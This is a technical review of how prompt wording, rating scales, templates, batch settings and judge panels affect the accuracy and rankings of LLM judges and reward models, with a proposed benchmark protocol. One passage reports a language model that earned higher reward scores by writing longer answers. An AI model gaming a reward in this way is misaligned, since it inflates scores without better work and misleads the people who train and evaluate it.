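Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer models with built-in reasoning as judges. In one task, the models judged whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. They were given the verified answer to each question. The task included 600 responses and 60 judge designs, which combined the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort.

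The base prompt contained a minimal instruction. The short in-context prompt added guidance and four examples. The long one had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely varied with the prompt (96.6% with the base version, 96.8% with the short one and 96.0% with the long one). Reducing the reasoning effort barely affected accuracy either. But the prompt substantially changed the kind of error. Leniency, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one.

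Leniency can fall because a judge accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more right ones, and the paper's error counts separate the two. Over 12,000 verdicts per prompt, the long prompt reduced wrong answers accepted from 330 to 249 but raised right answers rejected from 76 to 226. The table shows the change from the base prompt to the long one for five of the models, each with 1,200 verdicts per prompt.

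| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.1 → 93.7 | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.4 → 93.5 | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.9 → 97.6 | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.1 → 97.6 | 29 → 21 | 6 → 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.7 → 94.7 | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 |

DeepSeek was the most accurate of the ten models with the base prompt but ninth with the long one. Its leniency fell from 82.6% to 28.9%, yet it accepted slightly more wrong answers. Gemini had wrongly accepted many more answers than DeepSeek, so a stricter prompt had more errors to correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may also favour these responses because a related Gemini model wrote them.

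One rule in the long prompt could explain many of the extra rejections. Under that rule, a critical error makes the whole response incorrect even if the final answer looks plausible. A judge that follows it may reject a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the label, and most labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed about a response, their majority verdict became its label. This produced 553 of the 600 labels, and people decided the other 47. All 60 designs agreed on 429 responses, so none could be marked wrong on those. The 96.5% average therefore partly reflects how the labels were made. The average was 64.4% on the 47 responses that people labeled.

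The labels also affect which prompt looks better. On those 47 responses, the long prompt scored 66.3% and the base prompt 61.8%. The long prompt scored lower overall only because of the 124 responses on which nearly all the designs agreed, where any judge that disagreed with the majority was wrong by definition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, but this pattern only weakly supports that advice.

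The interaction remains when only the human decisions count. On the 47 responses, the long prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 75.5% to 87.2% and lowered DeepSeek's from 76.6% to 66.0%, widening the gap between them from about 1 point to 21. That gap is based on only 94 verdicts per judge and prompt. The responses were also chosen because the judges disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary items.

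### Rankings that change with the design

In the same paper, the ten models also rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Each model used every combination of three prompts and four number scales, giving 120 designs for each task. On a scale of 1 to 7, a design's average rating typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points.

A longer, more detailed prompt raised judges' agreement with people on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941 (where 1 is perfect), but agreement on sentiment stayed at about 0.96. The scale mattered too. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because 0 suggests a neutral sentence but here meant a moderately toxic one. The long prompt reduced this problem by describing what each score meant.

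No model agreed most closely with people under every combination of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the 12 combinations for toxicity, but ninth out of ten in two others. Some of these changes in rank may be due to chance, since the models were often nearly equal and the paper reports no repeat runs of the same design.

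Averaging over three models with the same prompt and scale reduced bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity compared with a single judge. Averaging over three prompts with one model reduced it less.

### How an automatic search works

If the best prompt depends on the judge, a developer can have software search for it. A language model proposes changed versions of an existing prompt, and the software runs the judge with each version on a set of test items. The software keeps the version that does best and repeats the process from there.

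With labelled items, the obvious choice is the version with the highest accuracy, though luck inflates its score. Suppose 13 versions are all truly 80% accurate, and the judge tries each one on a different set of 50 items. The best score would average about 89%. If all the versions use the same items, their errors overlap, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. A fair estimate of the gain has to come from items that the search never used.

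That test also needs enough items. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), agreement with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after software added labelled examples to a judge's prompt. The examples came from 20 items and the test used 10 others, so a few changed scores could account for the whole gain.

### Searching without labels

An early method avoided labels altogether. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, started from the idea that if pairs of answers are in random order, the better answer should come first about half the time. Their software reworded the instruction repeatedly and kept the version that brought the judge's choices closest to an even split. For two positions, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the shares of pairs in which the judge picks each one,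 the score is

fairness = $-\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.5 - p_1| + |0.5 - p_2|\right)$.

An instruction that leads the judge to pick the first answer 70% of the time scores −0.20. One that leads it to do so 55% of the time scores −0.05, so the software would keep the second instruction.

Across eight measures of summary quality, the method raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. These gains are large, but an even split doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because random choices would also produce one. The search probably helped mainly by reducing position bias.

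Averaging over both answer orders is simpler than searching for a better instruction, and it helped Llama more. On the four measures where Zhou, Wan and colleagues made the comparison, Llama's average correlation was 0.48 with the original instruction, 0.56 after the search, and 0.61 with the original instruction averaged over both orders. Combining the search with averaging raised it only slightly further, to 0.64.

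### Criteria found from one judge's mistakes

*Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used labels to find criteria that a judge was missing. GPT-4o judged 500 labelled pairs and got 92 wrong. For each mistake, GPT-4o was told which answer was better and wrote a criterion that might have prevented the error. The criterion was kept as a candidate if it led the judge to the right verdict. In one pair, GPT-4o had preferred a long, irrelevant answer to a correct two-word answer, so it wrote a criterion against extensive but tangential information.

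After filtering, the researchers kept the 16 criteria that corrected the most mistakes. The judge applies each one in a separate call, which produces 16 votes. These votes override the judge's original verdict only if the margin is greater than 4, which requires at least an 11–5 vote. The researchers chose this threshold using 200 other pairs.

The table shows accuracy on data that the search had not used. The RewardBench figures cover six subsets and exclude mathematics and code.

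| Judge | Test | Plain prompt | With the 16 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,000 new pairs from the same dataset | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 87.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RewardBench | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | RewardBench | 83.3 | 86.8 |

The criteria came from GPT-4o's mistakes, but they helped the two Qwen judges about as much. Extra calls alone don't explain GPT-4o's gain, because 16 votes based on fixed criteria raised its RewardBench accuracy to only 87.4%. There is no such comparison for the Qwen judges.

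Only the whole voting procedure, which takes 17 calls per pair, carried over. When Li, Zhang and colleagues put the discovered criteria into a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 86.9%, slightly less than with the plain prompt. The single prompt raised the score by 11 points on the LLMBar pairs, where wrong answers often look better than they are, but lowered it by almost 17 points on answers from AlpacaEval. The voting threshold prevented most of that loss by keeping the original verdict when the votes were close.

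### Choosing a search method for each judge

The best method of searching for a prompt can also depend on the judge. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko et al., 2026) compared 23 search configurations on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. The judges rated 500 turns from online shopping conversations on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as toxicity. At six points, the software used the human ratings of earlier turns to look for a better prompt. One method had a stronger model write 12 new rubrics, tested them alongside the current one and kept the best. Others chose worked examples or added rules.

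Only two of the 23 configurations were cost-effective for both judges, meaning no alternative was both cheaper and more accurate. The two were versions of the rubric-writing method. Adding rules and then rewriting the rubric gave the lowest error for GPT-5.4-nano, while for Gemma adding rules alone did as well as any more expensive method. These rankings are rough because each configuration was run only three times. The experiment also doesn't show whether a finished prompt works on another judge, because the software searched for prompts separately for each judge.

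A prompt can also overfit the data used in the search. Kleinkop and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the mix of high and low ratings changed abruptly after the 214th turn. Just after the change, the gains shrank for all 12 combinations of judge and configuration tested. In one set of runs, a rewritten rubric cut GPT-5.4-nano's error by 58% before the change, compared with the starting prompt. Immediately after the change, its error was 12% higher than with the starting prompt, but by the final stretch it was 25% lower.

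These results concern the size of rating errors, which can shrink without any change in preference accuracy. The software also received a reliable human rating after every turn, which few developers would have.

### Judges trained on one template

Developers can also fit the judge to the prompt. JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus are models trained for judging, and each comes with its own template, a fixed layout of instructions with spaces for the material. If the instructions never change during training, the judge can be rewarded for correct verdicts without learning to follow them. Given a new prompt, it may keep applying the standard it learned, or reply in its old format, which the new prompt's parser can't read.

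Researchers who test these judges often keep the original template for this reason. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports unexpected results from Prometheus 2 with every custom prompt, so it used the developers' template. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) changed the templates of all four judges as little as possible, but it had to make some changes because Prometheus's template was designed to rate single answers and the tests included comparisons. These precautions suggest that the template matters, but they don't show how much accuracy a judge loses with a different one.

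Training a judge with varied instructions should make it less dependent on any one prompt. Jia and colleagues trained a small judge on criteria that changed from pair to pair, and it followed new criteria more reliably than much larger general-purpose models. A judge trained on a single template is harder to compare fairly with others. It may score poorly on a shared prompt only because the layout is unfamiliar, but giving it its own template puts general-purpose judges at a disadvantage, because nobody has fitted their prompt to them. RewardBench's code already includes special templates for some trained judges.

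## How should a benchmark control for the judge prompt?

The prompt a judge is given can change its rank in a benchmark, and existing benchmarks differ in how they assign prompts to judges.

### Prompt policies in use

The RewardBench code has a default comparison prompt from MT-Bench. Kohli notes that the code also has special templates for some trained judges, including Prometheus, OffsetBias and Atla. According to the RewardBench instructions, judges in RewardBench 2 compare all four responses by default, with rating as an option, and developers can submit a custom prompt for their own model. The Ties domain always uses ratings, because a request there can have more than 20 responses.

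Malik and colleagues published each judge's results from its better format "to give LMs the best chance", because they considered the best way to prompt a judge an open question.

Tan and colleagues took the opposite approach when they compared models on JudgeBench. Every model received the Arena-Hard prompt, so only the model changed.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, tested judges with two prompts and listed each pairing of judge and prompt separately. The main chart in LMArena's announcement shows only the results for the Arena-Hard prompt, but the full results show how much a ranking can depend on the prompt. For six of the judges, the table gives the percentage of human votes each one matched and its rank among the six.

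| Judge | Arena-Hard prompt | AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7 (1st) | 67.1 (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3 (2nd) | 65.3 (3rd) |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.5 (3rd) | 62.8 (6th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.7 (4th) | 66.1 (2nd) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 (5th) | 65.3 (4th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.0 (6th) | 65.0 (5th) |

GPT-4o ranked first with both prompts, but GPT-4o mini fell from third to last. With about 16,000 pairs, GPT-4o mini's 3.7-point drop is far too large to be chance, but the differences of about half a point for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could be due to chance. On questions with checkable answers, all three judges tested with both prompts scored 4 to 9 points higher with the Arena-Hard prompt. This fits the prompt's design, since it tells the judge to write its own answer first.

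Giving every judge the same frozen prompt keeps the instructions equal and suits a user who plans to run that prompt whatever the model. But the prompt will suit some judges better than others, so differences in score can partly reflect that fit. Reporting each judge's best result across prompts is closer to what a careful developer could achieve, but the score then also depends on how many prompts someone tried. Special templates fall between these two approaches because they fit the prompt to some trained judges but not to the rest.

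Research on models that answer questions suggests that no prompt template is neutral. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) tested many templates on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and found no consistent pattern across models in which templates worked best. Llama-3-70B-Instruct still ranked first with every template, so a clear leader can stay first when the prompt changes. The ranking of closely matched models is less stable. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that rephrasing an instruction could change the models' relative performance as well as their scores.

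### How much the best result flatters a judge

Suppose a judge's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the variation is normal and independent. If a benchmark tries k prompts and reports the highest score, the expected gain over the judge's average is

gain = $c_k \times 2$ points,

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For two prompts, $c_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi} = 0.56$. The table also shows how much the reported score would vary if someone repeated the exercise with new prompts.

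| Prompts tried | Average gain from reporting the best | Standard deviation of the best | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Under these assumptions, the RewardBench 2 policy gives generative judges an advantage of about 1.1 points, because a scalar model that runs once with one setting gains nothing from it. Using the mean score across several prompts avoids this advantage, and the mean also varies less than the best score.

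The sampling error of a benchmark score is of similar size. For a judge that gets 71.7% on 1,729 items, roughly Lail and Markham's baseline, the 95% margin is

$1.96 \times \sqrt{0.717 \times 0.283 / 1729}$ = 2.1 points.

Choosing the best of two prompts raises a score by about half this margin, and choosing the best of five raises it by more than the full margin. Sampling error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but choosing the best prompt can only raise it. A larger benchmark would reduce the sampling error but leave most of the gain from choosing the best prompt.

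Part of the gain may be real, because some prompts work better than others. If the 2-point spread combines true differences between prompts with chance differences on these particular items, the real share of the gain is the true variance divided by the total variance. If chance alone would produce a spread of 1 point, that share is (4 − 1) / 4 = 75%. A developer who adopted the better of two prompts would then keep about 0.85 points of the 1.1-point gain on new items.

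The results from Frick and colleagues give a rough check on the assumed spread. The six judges' scores on human votes differed by an average of 1.6 points between the two prompts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Reporting each judge's better score instead of the mean of its two scores would have raised the average by 0.8 points. The gaps on checkable questions were much larger, but they all favoured the same prompt. Using that prompt raises every generative judge's score, so it mostly distorts the comparison with scalar models.

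Differences in how much judges' accuracy varies across prompts also distort their ranking. A judge whose accuracy varies by 1 point gains 0.6 points from using the better of two prompts, while one whose accuracy varies by 4 points gains 2.3. If both have the same average accuracy, the more variable judge will usually rank higher, even though its accuracy is less predictable for a user who writes a new prompt.

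### Scalar models have input settings too

Scalar models have no judge prompt, but software still has to format the text they read. A user of the RewardBench software reported that one scalar model's accuracy on the UltraFeedback dataset was 42.9% when the software processed one text at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. The number of texts processed at a time, called the batch size, should not affect accuracy.

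Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* traces differences in RewardBench results to several causes. Texts in a batch need equal lengths, so software pads the shorter ones with filler, which some models handle badly. Cutting long texts can remove the end marker where the model produces its score. One model gave five identical texts scores between −1.98 and −2.74. A user had also chosen the wrong chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the reply.

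The developers then turned off the cutting of long texts and moved the filler to the start. With the correct chat template, the model's accuracy on 985 pairs stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes. With the wrong template, it ranged from 46.5% to 47.9%, so the mistake raised the score by about 1.4 points. (The model scores harm, not helpfulness, which probably explains why it did worse than guessing.)

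Interconnects suggests that models with a larger average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers should be less sensitive to this noise, but the article's runs offer little support for that. After the fixes, three models with average gaps of 2.6, 0.8 and −0.2 each varied by about one point across batch sizes.

According to the article, an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy figures. Scalar models' scores are therefore inexact too, and their developers can also benefit from trying several settings. If accuracy varied by half a point between settings, choosing the best of five would add about 0.6 points. A benchmark should fix and publish the chat template, padding, length limit and batch size of scalar models, just as it should for the prompt of generative models.

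### A protocol for comparing judges

A benchmark could report two scores for each judge, since performance under equal conditions and best performance are both worth measuring. The first would be the judge's average score over a small set of prompts that every judge receives. The second would be its score with a prompt its developer chose.

Developers who submit a custom prompt should choose it on separate data. RewardBench 2's items are public, so they may already have tuned the prompt on the test. The benchmark could prevent this by setting aside 20% of its items for choosing prompts and keeping the labels of the rest private. The margin of error would grow only from 2.1 to 2.4 points. The items set aside, about 350, are too few to reliably separate two prompts that differ by a point or two, so developers will sometimes pick the slightly worse one. The score on the remaining items would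 still be a fair estimate for the prompt they picked.

The organizers should write the shared prompts before running any judge on the test. A language model can draft rewordings, but people need to check them. In *State of What Art?*, annotators rejected about 13% of 5,044 automatic rewordings of task instructions. The organizers should report separate averages for comparison and rating prompts, because the two formats give the judge different tasks.

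If a judge prompt includes worked examples, a benchmark should test it with several sets of them. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples with mostly "accept" verdicts made a judge more lenient, but examples with mostly "reject" verdicts didn't make it stricter. Accuracy also varied more between randomly drawn sets of examples than between the prompting methods being tested. A benchmark that used only one set could easily score one method above another just because of which examples were drawn.

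Averaging over prompts also lets the margin of error reflect differences between prompts. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, a score from one prompt has a margin of about 4.5 points as an estimate of the judge's average over similar prompts. The usual margin of 2.1 points accounts only for the choice of items. Using four prompts reduces the margin to about 2.9 points, while doubling the number of items with one prompt reduces it only to 4.2. Benchmarks should report the spread beside the mean, since a user with one prompt needs to know how far below the average its accuracy might fall.

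Four prompts also make it easy to balance the order of four answers. For each item, the correct response can appear in a different position under each prompt. If these positions are rotated across items so that, under every prompt, the correct response is in each position for a quarter of the items, position bias can't favour one prompt over another. This requires no extra calls.

Repeated runs are also necessary to separate noise from the effect of wording. Repeating a subset of the items is enough, as long as the prompt and the order are the same both times.

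A benchmark has to decide in advance how to score ties, because the rule affects generative judges far more than scalar models, whose fractional scores rarely tie. It needs a rule even if the judge compares each pair of responses in both orders. Tan and colleagues, for example, count one correct verdict and one tie as correct, but two ties as wrong. Reporting the tie rate lets readers recalculate the score under another rule.

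Refusals and unreadable replies should count as wrong in the main score. Suppose a judge returns a usable verdict on 1,650 of 1,763 items and gets 1,250 right. Its accuracy is 75.8% if the benchmark drops the items without a verdict and 70.9% if it counts them as wrong. Dropping them would reward a judge for not returning a usable verdict on hard items. Malik and colleagues note that safety filters may have blocked some requests in the Safety domain, where a refusal can have little to do with the model's judgement. The benchmark should also report the number of refusals and each judge's accuracy on the items that every judge completed.

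Two judges that take the same test need a paired comparison, which looks only at the items on which one is right and the other wrong. Suppose only judge A is right on 150 of 1,729 items and only judge B is right on 110. Judge A leads by 40 items, or 2.3 points, and the margin of error for that lead is

$1.96 \times \sqrt{150 + 110} / 1729$ = 1.8 points.

The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. If a researcher treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, the margin would be about 3 points and the lead would look inconclusive.

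That test applies only to the prompt in use. Suppose judge A's lead over judge B on five prompts is 3, 1, 4, −1 and 2 points. The average is 1.8 points, but with so few prompts the 95% margin of error is 2.4 points, so judge B could still be as good on average across other prompts of the same kind. Researchers can account for error from the choice of both items and prompts by repeatedly resampling both and recalculating the lead each time.

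Publishing the full prompts, settings, parser and individual verdicts lets others check all of this. Frick and colleagues also list the prompt's name beside each judge's name in their results. Other leaderboards could easily do the same.

### What the protocol costs

The table gives the number of calls for one judge in the comparison format, with four shared prompts and the 1,763 RewardBench 2 items outside the Ties domain.

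| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Four prompts on every item, with the order balanced | 7,052 |
| Repeat runs on 400 items with each prompt | 1,600 |
| A developer's trial of four prompts on 200 separate items | 800 |
| Total | 9,452 |

This is 5.4 times as many calls as a single run with one prompt. Testing every prompt in four orders, twice each, would take 56,416 calls, or 32 times as many. The smaller design can't measure each judge's position bias on every item, but a ranking doesn't need that measurement.

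A rough estimate from Landesberg's token counts is that the protocol would cost about $45 per judge with explanations of 200 tokens, and about $310 if the judge writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning each time. GPT-4.1-mini used about 500 tokens per call to rate one answer and 800 to compare two, so comparing four should take about 1,400. The estimate uses an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Longer answers would raise both costs. Most laboratories could afford this, though testing 100 reasoning judges would cost about $31,000.

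Scalar models are much faster to test. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes for an average model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion, so running each with several batch sizes would add little time.

### Nine judges can count for about two

A benchmark may also rank panels of judges that vote on each item. The RewardBench code supports panels with an odd number of judges. A panel can correct mistakes that its members make on different items, but not mistakes that most of them share.

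Kohli tested a panel of nine judge models from seven developers on 1,000 RewardBench items. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.44. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of items. With a correlation of 0.44, both will be wrong on about 5%, so each judge shares about half its mistakes with the other.

The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k times the variance of one judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

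$n = k / (1 + (k-1)\varphi)$.

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99. A hundred judges with the same correlation would count as 2.24 votes, and adding more judges could not raise this above 1 / 0.44 = 2.27.

The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of the items, while its best member was right on 95.5%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 99.5%. Picking the best of nine judges after seeing the results overstates that judge's accuracy, but on 1,000 items this could explain only about 1 point of the 2.8-point gap.

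Some of the correlation on RewardBench may come from position bias, since all nine judges tended to favour the first answer. But the average correlation was almost as high (0.39) when the same judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task with no answer order. Different wording, reversed labels and a higher temperature barely changed that figure, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. Choosing models from different developers didn't reduce the correlation much either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors on that task, the two models came from different companies.

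Frick and colleagues had slightly better results with a panel. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it matched 68.6% of human votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge, GPT-4o. With the AlpacaEval prompt, it led by 1.4 points. A gain of this size may be worthwhile, but a panel requires several times as many calls.

Shared errors can also get into a benchmark's labels. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 partly because GPT-4o and a Claude model had supplied its Factuality labels. On the sentence task, the errors of GPT-4o and a later Claude model correlated at 0.59, so the two models together count as only about 1.3 independent votes.

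### Do benchmark gains carry over to use?

A prompt that raises a judge's benchmark score is useful only if it also helps the judge choose answers or train a model. Three studies directly test the link between benchmark scores and performance in these uses, but none checks whether rewording a judge prompt improves both.

Malik and colleagues found a strong link for best-of-N sampling and a weak one for RLHF. Their 17 RLHF runs used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table shows five of the reward models. The last column gives the trained model's average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training.

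| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing answers, but it hardly improved the language model in training. Another reward model scored 17 points lower and gave the best RLHF result of all 17 runs. The benchmark did identify the reward models bad enough to spoil training. If RLHF results barely change between scores of 55.6 and 67.9, a prompt that adds 2 points may not visibly affect them. However, these experiments used scalar models, so they can't show what a better judge prompt would do.

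Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label answers to the same 8,000 requests. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Users then compared the trained models in blind tests, casting 12,190 votes. The trained models' scores in these tests correlated at 0.77 with the reward models' scores on the paper's benchmark. The best single predictor was a reward model's accuracy on human preferences, while its ability to rank whole language models had almost no predictive value. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with slightly worse trained models.

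The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 12 measures across 12 categories before identifying the best predictors, so luck may have inflated the result, as it can when many prompts are tried and the best is kept. All nine were dedicated reward models, and the experiment didn't vary any prompt.

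Landesberg studied generative judges in best-of-N sampling and measured recovery, the share of the improvement from a random choice to a perfect choice that the judge achieves. GPT-5's ratings of answers to 5,000 chat requests had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21.0%. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which requests had good answers overall, which doesn't help a judge choose among answers to the same request.

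Easy wrong answers can hide this problem. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Recovery from ratings was 86.7% on 300 RewardBench 2 items. RewardBench 2 uses different answers and labels, but the contrast suggests that a high score on it can overstate how well a judge will choose among several similar answers from one model.

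This study did vary the format, asking judges either to rate answers or to compare them. On pairs of answers, GPT-5's recovery was also higher with comparisons (61.2%) than with ratings (21.1%). When judges chose among four answers, however, comparing every pair led to lower recovery than rating did, both for GPT-4.1-mini (12.3% against 26.2%) and for GPT-5 (68.6% against 79.8%). These tests covered only 100 and 40 requests, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, a prompt format that works better on pairs may not work better on the task a developer cares about. In another small test, on 300 requests, telling the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%, a drop that could be chance.

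Other work has also found that a generative judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful it is for training. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The language model trained with Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B's got worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges gave better training results, but a version saved partway through a judge's own training could be more useful than the finished one. Accuracy on data like the judge's training data didn't predict which version would work best.

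One reason may be that training exposes weaknesses that a fixed test misses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to earn higher scores by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer length much steadier. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher-scoring reward model didn't always produce a better language model.

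The link may also be weak when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by their scores on its own benchmark and by their results in use. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO, and the correlations were lower for two older personalized benchmarks. The reported values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that each ranking contained only six models, so swapping two models could change a correlation noticeably.

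The computing time required helps explain why researchers haven't tested prompts in training. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, and comparing four prompts with even two runs each would take eight such runs. Best-of-N sampling needs no training. A judge could rate 16 stored answers to each of 500 requests in 8,000 calls per prompt. Repeating this with several prompts would show whether the prompts that raise benchmark accuracy also lead the judge to pick better answers.
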